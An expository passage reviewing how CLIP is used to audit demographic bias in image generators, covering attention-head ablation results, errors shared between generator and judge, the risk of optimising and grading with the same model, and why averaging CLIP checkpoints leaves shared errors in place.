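In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for these associations inside the network. The image encoder they studied, trained on the larger LAION-2B collection, has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. Each head gathers information from different parts of the picture and adds its own vector to the final embedding, so researchers can examine its contribution separately.

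In one test, CLIP sorted 25,416 photographs of people into 42 occupations. It labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male doctors, and correctly labelled only 13.4% of the female doctors and 37.2% of the male doctors. These errors would distort an audit that used CLIP to discard off-topic pictures. If a generator produced 50 male and 50 female doctors, a filter with these error rates would keep about 19 men and 7 women, and the balanced set would become about 74% male.

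Yasser and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by comparing each head's average contribution for an occupation with text embeddings for that occupation and for demographic descriptions such as "woman". They flagged heads that leaned clearly towards one description, then replaced each flagged head's output with its average over all the images. This removes whatever the head adds about a particular image.

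Doing this to four heads in the last three layers reduced the overall association between gender and predicted occupation by 5%, from a Cramér's V of 0.381 to 0.362 (0 means no association and 1 the strongest possible). Accuracy rose slightly, from 64.3% to 64.7%. Doing the same to random heads from those layers left the association unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002 over ten runs. Yasser and colleagues chose the cutoffs for flagging heads by testing 2,400 combinations on the same photographs, which favours their result, but that search alone is unlikely to explain a drop as large as 0.019.

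The effect on doctors was much larger than the average. The share of female doctors labelled correctly rose from 13.4% to 29.6%, and a single head in the last layer accounted for most of the change. But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points because the encoder mistook more of them for doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the procedure as a way to diagnose bias rather than fix it. An auditor would have another reason not to delete these heads, since CLIP's gender labels may also depend on them.

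The same method did little for age. With three flagged heads, it reduced the association with age only from 0.224 to 0.222, and the gap between young and older security guards didn't shrink. Either information about age is spread more widely through the network or the method is worse at finding it. The test also included only 29 older guards.

### When the generator and the judge share errors

Mandal and colleagues argue in *Generated Bias* that CLIP adds no outside bias when the generators already use it. This argument has some merit, because a question-answering model would bring its own stereotypes. CLIP is a sensible choice for studying the associations inside a generator.

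The argument fails, however, for an audit of what the pictures show, because CLIP can share the generator's bias. A generator may produce mostly women for "nurse" partly because its text encoder puts "nurse" close to "female nurse". Because of the same association, a CLIP match score is then higher for those pictures than for pictures of male nurses, which hides the skew.

Stable Diffusion already uses CLIP's text encoder, but an audit of its images also needs CLIP's image encoder, where Yasser and colleagues found the gender-related heads.

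An image generator and the model used to audit it can share errors even if they share no components. Girrbach and colleagues report that gender skew in LAION's captions correlates at 0.80 with the skew in Stable Diffusion's images and at up to 0.84 with the skew in CLIP. Even if the two models had nothing else in common, their biases would correlate at about 0.67 (0.80 × 0.84) across categories. CLIP is therefore likely to score an image as typical when it follows the same pattern as the web captions.

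Shared errors can also exaggerate a bias. Kuchlous and colleagues found a mild correlation across 146 professions between the lean of CLIP's text embeddings and the gender of the people Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew, but CLIP also supplied the gender labels. If it labels some male nurses as women because of their uniforms, the correlation rises even though the images haven't changed. The personality test in *Multimodal Bias* has a similar weakness. CLIP chose the adjectives for men and women, and its text encoder then measured how masculine or feminine those adjectives were. (The plan for occupations also included a comparison with salaries and workforce figures, which don't depend on CLIP.)

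### Optimising and grading with the same model

The problem is more serious when a method changes the images to raise a CLIP score and CLIP is also used to score the result, because the method can exploit any systematic error in the score. If CLIP associates short hair with men, giving more women short hair could make a mostly female set look more balanced by CLIP's count than it is.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) partly avoids this with a method called TES. TES first makes a quick preview of each image and uses CLIP to assign half of the images a male target and half a female one. During generation, it repeatedly estimates the finished picture and adjusts the prompt's embedding to bring that estimate closer to "a male person" or "a female person". A second term in the objective keeps the picture close to the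 original prompt, with closeness again measured by CLIP.

The evaluation uses demographic labels from the FairFace classifier. With these labels, a measure of gender imbalance in Stable Diffusion 2.1 fell from 0.85 to 0.26, where 0 means equal frequencies. This is reasonable evidence of a real change, because TES doesn't optimise the classifier.

The evidence that the pictures still fit their prompts is weaker. TES scored 30.08 on CLIP similarity to the prompt, slightly above the unmodified generator's 29.90, but TES's second term optimises this similarity. In a separate test, adding that term raised the score from 28.68 to 30.13. A third measure compares CLIP similarity to the prompt across groups to check whether image quality is equal. CLIP's preference for female nurses would appear in this measure as a difference in quality.

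Even FID, which doesn't use CLIP, is hard to interpret here. TES improved it from 259 to 226, but the reference was 10,000 faces from FairFace, a collection designed for demographic balance. Generating a wider range of people could therefore improve FID without making the faces more realistic. With a different prompt template, FID worsened from 275 to 304.

Onoda and colleagues provide a better check on optimisation. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with CLIP's race probabilities as the reward, then graded it with CLIP and with two models that had no part in the training: FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. Their fairness score for $D$ categories with shares $p_d$ is

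$$F=1-\frac{\sum_{d=1}^{D}\lvert p_d-1/D\rvert}{2\,(1-1/D)}$$

The score is 1 for equal shares and 0 if only one category appears. For five racial categories, training raised it from 0.42 to 0.66 according to CLIP, from 0.29 to 0.64 according to Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.49 to 0.77 according to FairFace. The gain was larger with both independent models than with CLIP, so it can't come only from exploiting CLIP's errors. A considerable imbalance remained, since the share of people FairFace classified as Black rose only from 3.4% to 8.4% in the run for which the paper gives a breakdown.

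The same study shows where optimisation begins to outrun the evidence. The training rewards the best example of each category in a set of $k$ images, so a larger $k$ gives rare categories more chances to earn credit. Each column of scores comes from a single training run:

| Judge | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=7$ | $k=13$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.440 | 0.575 | 0.664 | 0.683 | 0.703 |
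| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.275 | 0.571 | 0.642 | 0.635 | 0.629 |
| FairFace | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.773 | 0.759 | 0.759 |

All three scores rise up to $k=5$. After that, CLIP's score keeps rising while the other two level off or fall slightly. A developer using only CLIP's score would choose $k=13$ and report an improvement that doesn't appear in the other two scores. Onoda and colleagues chose $k=5$, the number of categories. They leave human evaluation to future work, so comparing the scores can reveal only errors that the three models don't share.

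### What changing checkpoints can show

Repeating an audit with another CLIP checkpoint takes little work and can expose a result that depends on one model's quirks. However, the sizes of scores from different checkpoints often aren't comparable. For example, Kim and colleagues' SaD measure gives a smaller divergence for the same images when a checkpoint separates the attribute less clearly.

The ranking of generators can change for the same reason. Suppose one generator turns an even split between people with and without glasses into 3:1 but gets gender right, and another makes the same error with gender but gets glasses right. A checkpoint that detects glasses better than gender will rank the first generator as worse, while one that detects gender better will rank the second as worse. Neither checkpoint is faulty, and they would agree on which generator is worse on each attribute alone.

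Agreement between CLIP checkpoints is weak evidence when they were trained on similar captions. Girrbach and colleagues found the same link between captions and gender bias in 12 CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. If each model's biases correlate with the captions at 0.84, any two models' biases will correlate with each other at about 0.7, even if their remaining errors are unrelated. Using different training sets doesn't solve this if both come from the web. Kuchlous and colleagues found the doctor–nurse association in OpenAI's CLIP, and Yasser and colleagues found it in a model trained on LAION-2B.

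Averaging over checkpoints, as Mandal and colleagues did with several of OpenAI's image encoders in *Generated Bias*, does not remove errors that the checkpoints share. Suppose each checkpoint's estimate has a typical independent error of 3 percentage points and a typical shared error of 4. The combined error for one checkpoint is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ points. Averaging nine checkpoints reduces the independent error to 1 point, but the combined error falls only to $\sqrt{1^2+4^2}\approx4.1$. The spread between checkpoints would also understate the uncertainty, because it reflects only the independent error.

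A judge with a different kind of training, such as FairFace, is more informative. Of the three judges that Onoda and colleagues used, only FairFace's labels showed a clear gender skew in the unmodified generator's images. An auditor who checked CLIP's nearly even split only against Qwen2.5-VL would have seen no reason to look further. FairFace could be wrong, though, and finding out would require human labels for a sample of the images.
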